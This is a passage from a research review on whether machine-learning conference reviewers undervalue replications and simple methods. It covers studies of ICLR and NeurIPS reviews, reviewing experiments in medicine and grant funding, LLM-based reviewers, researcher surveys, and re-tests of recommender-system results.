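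Huang counted only citations from other ICLR submissions, and only 22,302 of the papers (62%) had enough of them for a disruptiveness score. The analysis therefore omits many rejected papers that nobody cited, which are the ones reviewers were most likely right to reject.

The ranking of individual papers is also unstable. Huang compared the main version of the method with versions that followed fewer chains and processed them in a different order. Their rankings had a correlation of about −0.15 with the main version's, so a paper near the top of one list was slightly more likely than not to be in the lower half of the other. A measure this unstable is unlikely to agree with review scores. The main version still carries some information, since it ranked a heavily cited paper above another paper 83% of the time. But it ranked *Score-Based Generative Modeling through SDEs*, which won a prize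 at ICLR 2021, below almost three-quarters of the others.

Review scores have some connection with how often a paper is cited. Among the rejected papers that Huang could trace elsewhere, those that scored within half a point of the typical accepted score had a median of 9 citations, and the rest had a median of 5. Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) earlier found only a weak link between ICLR scores and citations in *An Open Review of OpenReview*.

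Huang also reports that reviewers badly underrate a group of "recognition-misaligned" papers. That finding is close to circular, because Huang defined the group as papers with high disruptiveness and low or disputed review scores. Huang's more interesting finding is that reviewers scored fashionable topics, such as generating video from text, higher than their later disruptiveness would justify, and niche topics, such as quantum machine learning, lower. This finding also depends on the unstable measure of disruptiveness.

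Even a perfect measure of disruptiveness would not show whether reviewers undervalue replication. A successful replication gives researchers a reason to continue in the same direction, so it should score close to 0, and reviewers who chose papers for disruptiveness would have to reject most such work. When Huang had a language model rate disruptiveness as a check, he gave "a careful empirical study" as an example of non-disruptive work in the instructions.

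### How criticism changed as reviewers took up language models

The ICLR reviews that Kargaran and colleagues studied may no longer be typical, because many more reviewers now use language models. Gusev compared ICLR reviews from the 2020 round to the 2027 round, whose reviews became public in November 2026.

Gusev used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to split each review into separate criticisms, each of which the authors could answer with one fix. On reviews for *Nature* and related journals, the model found at least part of 96.7% of the criticisms that people had identified. The model then grouped criticisms of the same paper that described the same problem. Nobody has checked the grouping against human judgment, but three other language models mostly agreed with it.

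The mix of criticisms changed considerably between the 2020–2022 rounds and the 2027 round:

| Kind of criticism at ICLR | 2020–2022 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 24% | 10% |
| Typos and formatting | 6% | 1% |
| Scope of the experiments | 13% | 18% |
| Statistical rigor | 2% | 7% |

Reviews contained about seven criticisms each in both periods, so these are changes in number and not just in proportion. Criticisms of statistical rigor rose from roughly 15 per 100 reviews to roughly 50. The additional training runs or error bars that some reviewers ask for would have exposed many of the false gains in the example of the 20 groups.

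Language models are one likely cause. According to Gusev, another 2026 study, by Wu and colleagues, found that ICLR reviews written with the help of language models mention originality less. If this continues, reviewers may criticize replications less often for using an old method and more often for testing it on too few datasets. That might be an improvement, but reviewers can always ask for another dataset, and Purkayastha and colleagues found that unjustified requests of this kind are already the most common poor objection.

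The review form is another possible cause. In 2027, ICLR asked for "critical weaknesses" instead of "weaknesses", which may have discouraged reviewers from listing typos. The form also differed in 2023, when, for that year only, it had a separate field for clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility. That year, 50% of the problems that several reviewers raised about the same paper involved clarity, novelty or reproducibility, compared with 42% the year before and 39% the year after. Reviewers apparently write more about a topic when the form has a field for it, so the number of complaints about novelty depends partly on how the organizers design the form.

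Reviews of the same paper have also become more alike. Gusev measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of problems both raised by the number in the shorter list. This overlap averaged 12.0% in 2026 and 21.3% in 2027. A third reviewer added an average of 6.12 new problems in 2026 and 5.46 in 2027.

Pairs of reviews of the same paper overlapped more when a detector flagged both as probably involving a language model than when it flagged neither, by 4.5 points in the last two rounds. Gusev attributes 5.6 points of the 9.3-point rise in overlap between those rounds to pairs with flagged reviews, but this is an accounting breakdown, not a causal estimate. The detector flagged 62.7% of the 2027 reviews, but it also flags about 40% of human reviews that a language model has only polished, and a stricter detector flagged only 16.8%.

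Agreement between reviewers is harder to interpret when they may have used the same language model. If two reviewers independently write that a paper lacks novelty, an area chair has good reason to take the point seriously, but if both got it from the same model, it is closer to one opinion than two. Researchers who count objections across reviews will have the same difficulty with data from recent years.

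### The missing label

The main gap in this evidence is that none of these studies identifies which submissions are replications or simplification work. Kargaran and colleagues label what reviewers said about a paper but not what kind of paper it was, and Gusev's categories also describe only criticisms. The data therefore don't separate replications that reviewers called unoriginal from the thousands of supposedly new methods that reviewers rightly called unoriginal.

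The conferences' own records don't solve this problem. In 2026, NeurIPS introduced contribution types that identify at least the negative results, but few reviews of its rejected papers are public. ICLR's archive includes the rejected papers, but the researchers who studied it had no such label.

A language model could add the labels to ICLR's archive, as long as people checked a sample of them. If ICLR accepted 32% of submissions overall but only 22% of replications, a standard statistical test would need about 160 replications to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many replications would be 1.4% of the papers from 2025 alone in Kargaran and colleagues' archive.

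A lower acceptance rate for replications could mean that they were badly done. Comparing them with other papers that got the same soundness scores would be more informative. If the replications still got lower contribution scores and were rejected more often, reviewers would be rejecting them for some reason other than soundness, such as the lack of a new method or a result that everyone already believed.

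## Experiments on reviewing

Public reviews that complain about novelty tend to give low scores, but testing whether a lack of novelty causes the low scores requires an experiment. The experimenter gives the same paper to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and changes one thing for one group. If the groups' average scores differ by more than chance would explain, the change caused the difference.

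Nobody seems to have published a reviewing experiment that varies the novelty, simplicity or benchmark rank of a machine-learning paper. The closest experiments measure how often two committees disagree about a paper, vary some other feature of the paper, or come from medicine.

### Two committees for each paper

In 2014, the NeurIPS program chairs sent a random tenth of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling the committees that another committee was judging the same paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) covers 882 papers from that experiment.

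| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |

Disagreement on a quarter of the papers may sound tolerable, but most of the agreement was about papers that neither committee wanted. In 2014, the 22 papers that both committees accepted account for 44 acceptances and the 43 disputed papers for one each, which makes 87. If one committee accepted a paper, the chance that the other did too was therefore 44 in 87, or 51%. In 2021 it was 198 in 401, or 49%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers by drawing lots would have managed 26% and 23%. (The 2014 sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence put the true figure for that year somewhere between 38% and 62%.)

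Rejections look more reliable than acceptances because any committee rejects most papers. The other committee accepted only 18% of rejected papers in 2014 and 15% in 2021. But of the 65 papers that at least one committee accepted in 2014, the other committee rejected 43, or two-thirds, and the share was the same in 2021. So a rejection is poor evidence either that a paper was not good enough or that its reviewers were prejudiced.

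Suppose 80 sound replications each have a 50% chance of acceptance at every conference, which is about what a typical accepted paper has with a second committee. Through bad luck alone, about 20 will be rejected twice in a row, and about 10 of those will be rejected a third time. Researchers whose papers were rejected three times could easily conclude that reviewers don't want replications.

Selection for talks and spotlights depended even more on luck. In 2021, one committee recommended 29 of the papers for a talk or spotlight and the other recommended 25, but they agreed on only 3. If ICLR is similar, the talk it gave to *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* is weaker evidence of what reviewers value than the three top marks are.

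Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of disputed papers and asked them to explain the disagreement. They received answers for 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In other cases, the committees valued the contribution differently, or one had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as a faulty proof or very similar earlier work. A paper's apparent novelty can therefore depend on whether anyone on its committee knows the earlier work.

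Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a review score is personal opinion. They divided each 2014 score into the opinion shared by the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed generosity, shared and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the remaining variation. They mention novelty as a subjective criterion and rigor as a more objective one, but they had no separate scores for the two to test this.

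Neither experiment could detect a prejudice that both committees share. If every reviewer automatically rejected replications, those rejections would count as agreement. Cortes and Lawrence similarly note that two committees that chose papers by their number of references would agree perfectly but make poor choices. They even see some value in disagreement, since one committee may accept a type of paper that another wrongly rejects.

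### Did the marks predict citations?

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers from 2014. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

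Part of the difference may be statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high marks and a correlation usually shrinks when the scores in a sample are similar. But the reviewers had also answered a question much closer to the complaint. They judged whether a paper was different enough from typical submissions to have a potentially major impact, or "incremental and unlikely to have much impact" even if correct and well executed. A careful replication would probably have fallen into the second group.

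Among accepted papers, the answers had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations. This was higher than the correlation for the overall mark, but it accounts for less than 3% of the variation in citations. The two committees also agreed less on the answers than on the overall mark, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.55, though a question with only two possible answers tends to produce lower correlations. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations best, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then find easier to use.

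### Changing one fact about a paper

Some conferences had begun asking authors to disclose earlier rejections, and authors worried that reviewers would hold these against them. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of disclosure alone in an experiment at ICML 2020, in which 133 students and recent graduates each reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers. The participants knew that writing good reviews could earn them an invitation to review for ICML, but not that the experiment had another purpose.

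In an experiment by Stelmakh and colleagues, each of 19 papers had a short checklist on its first page. For a random half of the reviewers, the checklist stated only whether the authors had submitted code. For the other half, it also stated that NeurIPS had rejected the paper the year before. The researchers compared the two groups' average scores for each paper and averaged the differences across all the papers. They then reshuffled the reviewers between the groups 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone could produce.

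Reviewers who read about the rejection gave overall scores 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 1.30. On 5-point scales, their scores were 0.46 lower for quality, 0.44 lower for clarity and 0.36 lower for significance. Their originality scores were 0.21 lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

The lower mark for clarity is the most revealing result, because a past rejection cannot make the same text harder to read. Once reviewers had a reason to think badly of a paper, they marked it down for other things too. Reviewers who recognize an old method may do the same, and their complaints about the experiments and writing may partly come from disappointment with the idea.

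These reviewers were beginners, and experienced reviewers may behave differently. But Stelmakh and colleagues estimate that about 35% of ICML's own reviewers that year were also fairly junior, and every submission had at least one of them.

### The experiment nobody has run

A similar design would work for benchmark rank. For a paper that reports 92% on a little-known benchmark, the experimenter could tell half the reviewers that the previous record was 91% and the other half that it was 93%. To test the effect of novelty, one version of a paper could cite an invented earlier paper that proposed the same method. Simplicity is harder to vary, because adding a part to a method changes it, but one version could present the same idea with more elaborate mathematics.

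Reviewers will accept corrected papers. In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) tested whether reviewers stick to their first marks. They gave some participants a flawed version of a paper and corrected it after those participants had submitted their reviews.

The experiment need not be large either. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that scores from different reviewers of the same paper have a variance of about 1.5 on a 10-point scale. With that variance, about 190 reviews, split evenly between the two versions, would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. NeurIPS collected roughly 6,000 reviews in 2014. But a conference would have trouble deceiving reviewers about real submissions, so the experimenter would need volunteers and papers whose authors had agreed.

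Conferences still run experiments, but on other questions. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg et al., 2023) tested at NeurIPS 2022 whether needless length affects how people rate a review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a randomized experiment at ICML 2026 on reviewers' use of language models.

### Positive results in medicine

Medical researchers have run something close to the missing experiment. Emerson, Warme and colleagues wrote two versions of a fictitious report on a trial comparing two ways of giving antibiotics around joint or spine surgery. In one version, one treatment worked better, and in the other there was no difference. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, 210 reviewers for two orthopedic journals each judged one version. The experimenters chose a question on which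 doctors were divided, so that either answer would be equally useful.

Of the reviewers who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publishing it, compared with 80.0% of those who read the version with no difference. They also gave its methods section a higher score, 8.24 against 7.53, although the methods sections were identical. Both versions contained the same five deliberate errors, and reviewers found an average of 0.41 of them in the positive version and 0.85 in the other.

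The effect differed between the two journals. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that at one journal 98% of reviewers recommended the version with a positive result and 71% the version with a null result. At the other, the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, four-fifths of reviewers were willing to publish the null result. But a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions can reject a paper that its reviewers like only slightly less, so a preference of the same size might do more harm there.

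If machine-learning reviewers look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them, they will criticize the experiments in a replication that finds no gain more than those in an equally careful paper that reports a state-of-the-art result. Those criticisms may all be correct. Comparing replications with other papers that received the same soundness scores would then understate any bias against replications, because some of the bias would already be reflected in those scores.

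The experiment is only loosely comparable to reviewing in machine learning. One version of the fictitious trial reported a negative result, because it found no difference between treatments, but the trial wasn't a replication. Neither version proposed a new treatment, so the experiment tests something closer to the demand for better scores than to the demand for new methods.

### Very new ideas can lose marks too

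The closest study of novelty itself is *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), which concerns grant proposals at an American medical school. Each of 142 medical researchers received 15 short proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150 on endocrine disease, without the applicants' names. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on "disease care, patients, or research."

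Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the percentage of its pairs of subject terms that had never appeared together in any paper in the PubMed database. The terms were the standard ones that librarians use to index medical papers. A proposal with 12 terms has 66 possible pairs, so 6 new pairs would give it a score of 9%. The researchers then ranked the proposals by this score.

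Overall, more novel proposals got lower marks, but marks rose with novelty at the low end, and most of the decline came from the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight line fitted to the data drops by 2.67 points from the least to the most novel proposal, which is misleading because it hides this pattern.

This complicates the complaint that reviewers reward novelty. If conference reviewers behave in the same way, they prefer a moderately new idea to both a familiar one and a radical one. Rogers and Augenstein suspected that reviewers in language processing have this preference. Reviewers would still rate a replication below a small variation on last year's method, but they might also rate an idea with no clear predecessors below that variation. Telling reviewers to value novelty less could lower their ratings of radical ideas even further.

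Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned proposals to evaluators but couldn't randomize how novel each proposal was, so their evidence on novelty is weaker than experimental evidence. They adjusted for each proposal's topic, length and references and for the applicant's publications, which limited this part of the analysis to 689 of the 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. They acknowledge that very novel projects may be less promising on average.

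A research proposal has no results yet, so an evaluator has to guess whether a strange idea will work. A finished paper can include a benchmark score, which partly answers that question. The demand for high scores may therefore help some radical methods that reviewers would otherwise distrust.

The random assignment does support a different finding, that evaluators scored the proposals closest to their own research about one point lower than those furthest from it, probably because experts notice more problems. People who know the original method well are the natural reviewers for a replication, so they may judge it unusually strictly even if they have nothing against replications.

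### Changing the instructions for language models

Testing different reviewing instructions is easier with language models than with hundreds of human reviewers. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, had three freely available models rate 1,500 papers from ICLR 2024. The models worked either without guidelines or with the official ones from ACL Rolling Review, NeurIPS or ICLR. The table gives the root mean squared error between a model's ratings and the human reviewers' averages on a 10-point scale, a measure of typical distance that gives large misses extra weight.

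| Guidelines | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
| ACL Rolling Review | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.32 |
| ICLR | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.89 |
| NeurIPS | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

All three models came closest to the human ratings when given the NeurIPS guidelines, even though the papers were from ICLR. Li and colleagues infer that criteria refined by years of conference practice also work well for machines. But when they had ChatGPT rewrite the guidelines as short instructions, the errors with the NeurIPS version rose to between 3.08 and 3.32, and its advantage disappeared. The format or wording may have mattered more than the criteria.

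The study's sets of guidelines differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of demanding novelty. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) comes closer, because one of its five sets of instructions requires "clear novelty" for a rating of 6 or more. But those instructions also tell the model to act as an area chair and to choose the lower rating when in doubt.

The measure is also a problem, because guidelines that make a generous model stricter will bring its ratings closer to people's even if those ratings still don't reflect which papers people prefer. If the papers' average human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, a program that gave every paper the mean of those ratings would have an error of 1.5 and beat every model in the table. Li and colleagues also didn't check whether replications or simple methods did better under one set of guidelines than another.

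Even a well-controlled experiment with language models as reviewers would be weak evidence about people, because the models judge novelty differently. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) found that they pay less attention than human experts to novelty when identifying a paper's weaknesses. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues found that claims about novelty favored the paper 62% of the time in human reviews, 83% in one AI system's reviews and 41% in another's. An experimenter could therefore get opposite results by choosing a different system.

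AI reviewers can also respond to features of a paper that their instructions don't mention. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 504 ICLR papers in more and less confident language while keeping the content the same. AI reviewers consistently preferred the more confident versions, and changing the review instructions didn't reverse this preference. This might put a cautiously worded replication at a disadvantage, though human reviewers may or may not share the preference.

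Li and colleagues did draw on human behavior in one part of their study, where they gave a language model 30 detailed human reviews from ICLR 2024 and asked it to write a checklist of what reviewers look for. The checklist lists an incremental contribution or a "re-implementation of existing ideas" as a frequent and critical flaw. Thirty reviews are too few to show how frequent it is, and the word "critical" came from the model.

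Experiments on language models are more useful for testing edited papers and instructions before giving them to human reviewers. They also apply directly to reviews that people write with a model's help, because the instructions given to the model can affect the decision on a real paper.

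## What researchers say in surveys

Surveys can reveal replications that have no reviews because nobody submitted them. In the surveys so far, a large majority of natural language processing researchers say their field puts too much emphasis on benchmarks, and computing education researchers most often blame the demand for novelty for the shortage of replications. But people who care about these problems are more likely to answer surveys about them, and they may not review papers the way their answers suggest.

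### What language researchers thought of benchmarks

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of natural language processing researchers taken about half a year before ChatGPT came out. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and then guessed how many active researchers in the field would agree. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The results cover only these 327, about 5% of the 6,323 people who met that criterion.

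| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on optimizing performance on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should do more to use insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| Most research published in the field is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |

The sample overrepresented Americans, who made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It probably overrepresented Twitter users too, since 37% of respondents had heard about the survey there. Still, the 95% of researchers who didn't answer would have to be split about evenly on benchmarks for the true figure to fall to half. Resentment over rejections is also less likely than usual to explain the results, because everyone in the sample had recently published and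 39% had at least 21 publications. However, the sample leaves out researchers who gave up after repeated rejections.

The statement about benchmarks does not cover reviewers or replication, and people could agree with it because they want more novelty. When asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, the largest group of respondents (33%) chose new ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. Someone with that view might dislike leaderboards and still find replication uninteresting.

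Michael and colleagues were interested in the guesses because researchers who misjudge their colleagues' views may make bad decisions. Their example is an early-career researcher who avoids an important topic because others seem not to value it and papers on it would be hard to get past reviewers. Suppose this researcher has a paper without a record score, and three reviewers are chosen at random from the field. If 65% of the field thinks benchmarks get too much attention, there is a 73% chance that at least one reviewer disagrees. If 88% think so, the chance is 32%. A researcher who believes the figure is 65% when it is 88% might therefore decide not to submit the paper.

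But the survey average exaggerates how wrong people were. Respondents chose among five ranges, and the highest, 80–100%, was counted as 90%. The right answer, 88%, fell in that range, so choosing a wrong range pulled the average down. If three-eighths of respondents had chosen the right range and the rest had picked at random, the average would also have been 65%.

It is harder to explain why organizers had to warn reviewers against demanding record scores if 88% of active authors, many of whom presumably also review, disliked the focus on benchmarks. Perhaps the reviewers who demand records are mostly beginners who had published too little to count in the survey. Or perhaps people object to benchmark-chasing in general but still want a better score when they judge a particular paper.

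### Two complaints about inexperienced reviewers

Some researchers blame inexperienced reviewers. One advised anyone who wants a paper accepted to use the latest neural models and report state-of-the-art results, in a comment submitted for a panel on reviewing at the ACL's 2022 conference (comment 265, hosted by LMU Munich). Inexperienced reviewers, the researcher wrote, complain about anything older and treat an analysis of a system's errors as proof that the system wasn't very good. The researcher concluded that a bad machine-learning paper gets in more easily than an insightful one that challenges the field.

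A senior academic (LMU, comment 149) also thinks many reviewers are unqualified, but worries that they are too easily impressed. In this academic's view, reviewers who know only the last six months of research accept papers that rediscover old insights with a newer model. The academic wants senior researchers to do more of the reviewing and to insist on meaningful contributions.

The two comments fit Lipton and Steinhardt's suspicion that reviewers demand new architectures because they are inexperienced, but neither writer offers evidence beyond their own experience. Senior reviewers might not help replications much, because a reviewer who knows the older literature will be better at noticing that a paper repeats it.

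Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, report that simple methods are becoming harder to publish even when they beat the state of the art, because reviewers say the methods lack technical novelty. The three researchers think this encourages authors to make methods artificially complex, which makes the results harder to reproduce. If they are right, many reviewers don't follow Black's advice about simple ideas with record scores. However, authors whose simple methods were accepted without trouble have little reason to write about it.

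### Agreement that evaluation is too weak

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which runs one of the large AI conferences, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics and half from North America. In the part on evaluation, 75% agreed that a lack of rigor in evaluating AI systems was impeding research progress, and 8% disagreed. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, so people who already worried about evaluation may have been more likely to answer this part. (Only 31% answered the questions about robots and other embodied AI.)

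This lends some support to the claim that the field is worse off than it could be, but it doesn't show that reviewers are responsible. When asked about the biggest challenge in evaluating AI systems, 40% of respondents chose a lack of suitable methods, 26% the difficulty of seeing inside the systems, and 18% the time and cost. The questions also cover systems that companies deploy, which conference reviewers may never assess.

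### Software engineers want more novelty and more replication

Software engineering also publishes largely at selective conferences. Before the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), Storey and van der Hoek asked researchers in the field what worked, what didn't and what they would change. They received 280 completed responses, half of them from Europe.

Massacci and Mbaka (2026), in *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, searched the survey answers for words such as "novel", "new", "rigor" and "replication". They report that many more respondents complained about the neglect of replication than about excessive rigor, but give no counts or response rate. They were also arguing for a reform in which one paper would propose an idea and anyone could publish a separate paper testing it.

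The reprinted statements differ on what reviewers undervalue. One respondent says reviewers are reluctant to accept a replication because they don't think its results are new. Another wants reviewers to look for new ideas instead of "the most thorough evaluations", and remembers when a great idea with preliminary experiments was often enough. A third thinks conferences favor sound but incremental work over both disruptive ideas and replications. Boudreau and colleagues found a similar preference among evaluators of grant proposals, who liked moderately new ideas best.

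At most 53 of the 280 respondents (19%) used any of the search words, and some of those wanted more novelty. But the questions were open-ended, so people who didn't mention replication may still have thought it undervalued.

Several other papers draw on the same 280 survey respondents, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. *From Papers to Progress* (2026) reports that respondents noticed "incentives that reward novelty over consolidation". *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), which used an AI model to sort the answers, declines to estimate how common any view is.

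Respondents in *The Competence Crisis* (2026) often described reviewing in software engineering as more constructive than in AI or security, so the problem may be worse in machine learning. But the respondent who complained about replications thought machine learning was better in one way, because it at least has "a race on improving things", while software engineers expect only novel ideas.

### Replications that nobody submitted

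Garcia, Lovellette and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research*, asked directly about replications that never became papers. They study how people learn to program. They advertised the survey on a mailing list and social networks and asked colleagues to pass it on, so the response rate is unknown. They received 116 responses in eight weeks.

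Of these respondents, 53 said they had done a replication, and 29 gave numbers. Multiplying out the averages gives the following totals:

| Stage | Replications |
|---|---|
| Performed | About 77 |
| Submitted | About 57 |
| Published | About 47 |

About 20 of the unpublished replications were never submitted, and about 10 were submitted but never published. Five of the 29 people had never submitted a replication. If these figures are typical, a study of reviews alone would miss two-thirds of the unpublished replications.

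Respondents eventually published about 82% of the replications they submitted, which suggests that replications can be published. But seven of the 29 respondents reported rejections, and some papers may have gone to several venues before one accepted them. Garcia and colleagues also warn that respondents may have forgotten or left out their failures. In 2016, Ahadi and colleagues found less encouraging results among 73 researchers in the same field, of whom 18% had published a replication and 19% had tried to publish one without success.

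Reviewers don't necessarily explain why these replications went unsubmitted. The survey question counted anyone who had used a published teaching method in their own classroom, and many teachers do that with no intention of writing a paper. Researchers in other fields also repeat experiments for their own purposes. In a preliminary survey for *A Framework for Supporting the Reproducibility of Computational Experiments* (2025), which covers several sciences, 83% of respondents had tried to reproduce someone else's experiment.

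Garcia and colleagues also asked why their field doesn't do more replications, and sorted the written answers by theme. People could mention several reasons.

| Reason | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| The field or its reviewers expect novelty | 58% |
| Replications are hard to do | 30% |
| Other researchers give them little recognition | 24% |
| They don't help with jobs or promotion | 20% |
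| They are hard to publish | 18% |
| Reviewers are biased against work that isn't novel | 15% |

Far more respondents blamed a general demand for novelty than blamed biased reviewers. Some described reviewers who ask "what's the novelty in this?" One had a replication rejected by a reviewer who seemed to think it should have copied the original study exactly. Another thought that colleagues value replications but find it more fun to design their own studies, a preference that better reviewing instructions wouldn't change.

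Others were afraid that if the original result didn't hold, they would offend the original researchers, make an enemy, or be attacked by the community. This fear might keep the most useful replications from being published, and the reason wouldn't appear in any review.

In the same study, Garcia and colleagues also counted replications directly instead of relying on anyone's memory. They found 63 among 2,516 papers at five venues from 2019 to 2025, or 2.5%, compared with 2.4% in an earlier count for 2009 to 2018. One of the five, the journal *Computer Science Education*, published a special issue on replication in 2022, and 4 of its 19 papers that year were replications. It published no replications in 2021 or 2023. Four papers are very few, but they suggest that researchers will do replications if a journal asks for them.

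Machine-learning researchers may avoid replications for different reasons than teachers do. A teacher who repeats a study needs students, a suitable course and often an ethics committee's approval, while someone who re-tests an image classifier may need only code and a graphics card. Because machine-learning researchers face fewer practical obstacles, the demand for novelty could be a bigger reason for them. Or they may do many more informal re-tests and abandon fewer replications that they had hoped to publish.

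### How the answers compare with the reviews

Survey answers and public reviews both show that novelty matters a great deal. Kargaran and colleagues found that criticism of novelty was the strongest predictor of a low rating at ICLR, and respondents in computing education mentioned novelty more than any other obstacle. Some software engineers resent demands for thorough evaluations, and Purkayastha and colleagues found a related problem in language-processing reviews, where some reviewers asked for extra experiments without justification.

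One commenter (comment 265) thinks a state-of-the-art result is the best way to get a paper into a conference, but Purkayastha and colleagues found that reviewers complained less often about the lack of such a result than about a lack of novelty.

Both could be right if authors hold back papers that don't set records. Suppose 100 labs each finish a sound paper that doesn't beat the best score, and reviewers would complain about this for half of the papers. If every lab submits, 50 papers get the complaint. If 80 labs expect it and don't submit, only 10 papers do. Someone counting complaints would conclude that reviewers care much less about records, even though the reviewers hadn't changed their behavior.

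Psychologists have found a way to estimate how much work goes unpublished that doesn't rely on researchers' memories. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a comparison by Scheel and colleagues between ordinary papers and registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. Positive results appeared in 96% of the 152 ordinary papers and 44% of the 71 registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the difference, but many negative results probably never reached the ordinary journals.

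Surveys of machine-learning researchers would be more useful with fewer questions about opinions and more about recent decisions. Survey designers could ask a random sample of authors whether they had dropped a replication in the past two years, how far it had got and why they stopped. If 20% had dropped one, about 250 answers would estimate that share to within 5 percentage points, provided the respondents were typical. Comparing authors whose last paper was accepted with those whose last was rejected would show how much of the complaint about reviewers comes from disappointment.

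## Studies that re-tested published gains

In several areas of machine learning, gains reported in accepted conference papers shrank or disappeared when other researchers tuned the old and new methods equally well. Some of these re-tests appeared at leading conferences and won prizes, so reviewers don't reject all such work. The re-tests are good evidence that reviewers rewarded some false gains, but much weaker evidence that demands for novelty and state-of-the-art results were the reason.

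### How a fair re-test works

A re-test should leave no difference between two methods except the idea in question. Researchers try to achieve this in four ways:

1. They run every method on the same data, divided in the same way into a part for training, a part for choosing settings and a part for the final test.
2. They give every method the same chance to find good settings, for example the same number of trials.
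3. They train each method several times with different seeds and report how much the scores vary.
4. They include strong, simple methods that the original authors may have left out.

As in the example of the 20 groups, more seeds can expose a lucky winner, but only equal tuning exposes a weak baseline.

### Simple recommenders against neural networks

A recommender system predicts which films, articles or products a person will like. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) searched four conference series for papers from 2015 to 2018 that used deep learning to produce ranked lists of recommendations, and found 18. Where code or data was missing, they wrote to the authors and waited 30 days. They could reproduce seven of the 18.

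The researchers ran the seven neural methods with their original code and settings, and compared them with much simpler methods. The simplest recommends the most popular items to everyone. Another, called nearest neighbors, recommends items that tend to appeal to the same people as the items a user already likes. They tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple method with settings to tune.

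The table gives one result for each neural method. "Hit rate" is the share of users whose one hidden item appeared in their list, "recall" is the share of a user's hidden items that the list contained, and "precision" is the share of the list that the user had liked.

| Neural method | Conference | Test | Neural method | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | SIGIR | Scientific articles, hit rate in top 5 | 80.7% | 82.3% |
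| MCRec | KDD | Films, precision in top 10 | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| CVAE | KDD | Scientific articles, recall in top 50 | 7.7% | 18.4% |
| CDL | KDD | Scientific articles, recall in top 50 | 5.4% | 21.4% |
| NeuMF | The Web Conference | Pinterest images, hit rate in top 5 | 70.2% | 71.1% |
| SpectralCF | RecSys | Films, recall in top 20 | 18.4% | 29.1% |
| Mult-VAE | The Web Conference | Films, recall in top 20 | 26.3% | 22.0% |

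Some of the neural methods did better on other tests. CVAE and CDL did best on some datasets when the recommendation list had 100 items or more. NeuMF clearly beat the simple methods on a set of film ratings, but a linear method called SLIM beat NeuMF. Mult-VAE, the one clear success, did 10% to 20% better than the best simple method but at most 5% better than SLIM.

#### SpectralCF, from claimed gain to re-tested gain

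The recommendation program SpectralCF treats users and items as a network and looks for patterns in the links between them. Its developers tested it on three datasets, including a million film ratings from the website MovieLens. They described a standard test in which they picked 80% of the ratings at random for training, hid the other 20%, and counted how many of the films with hidden ratings the program recommended to each user.

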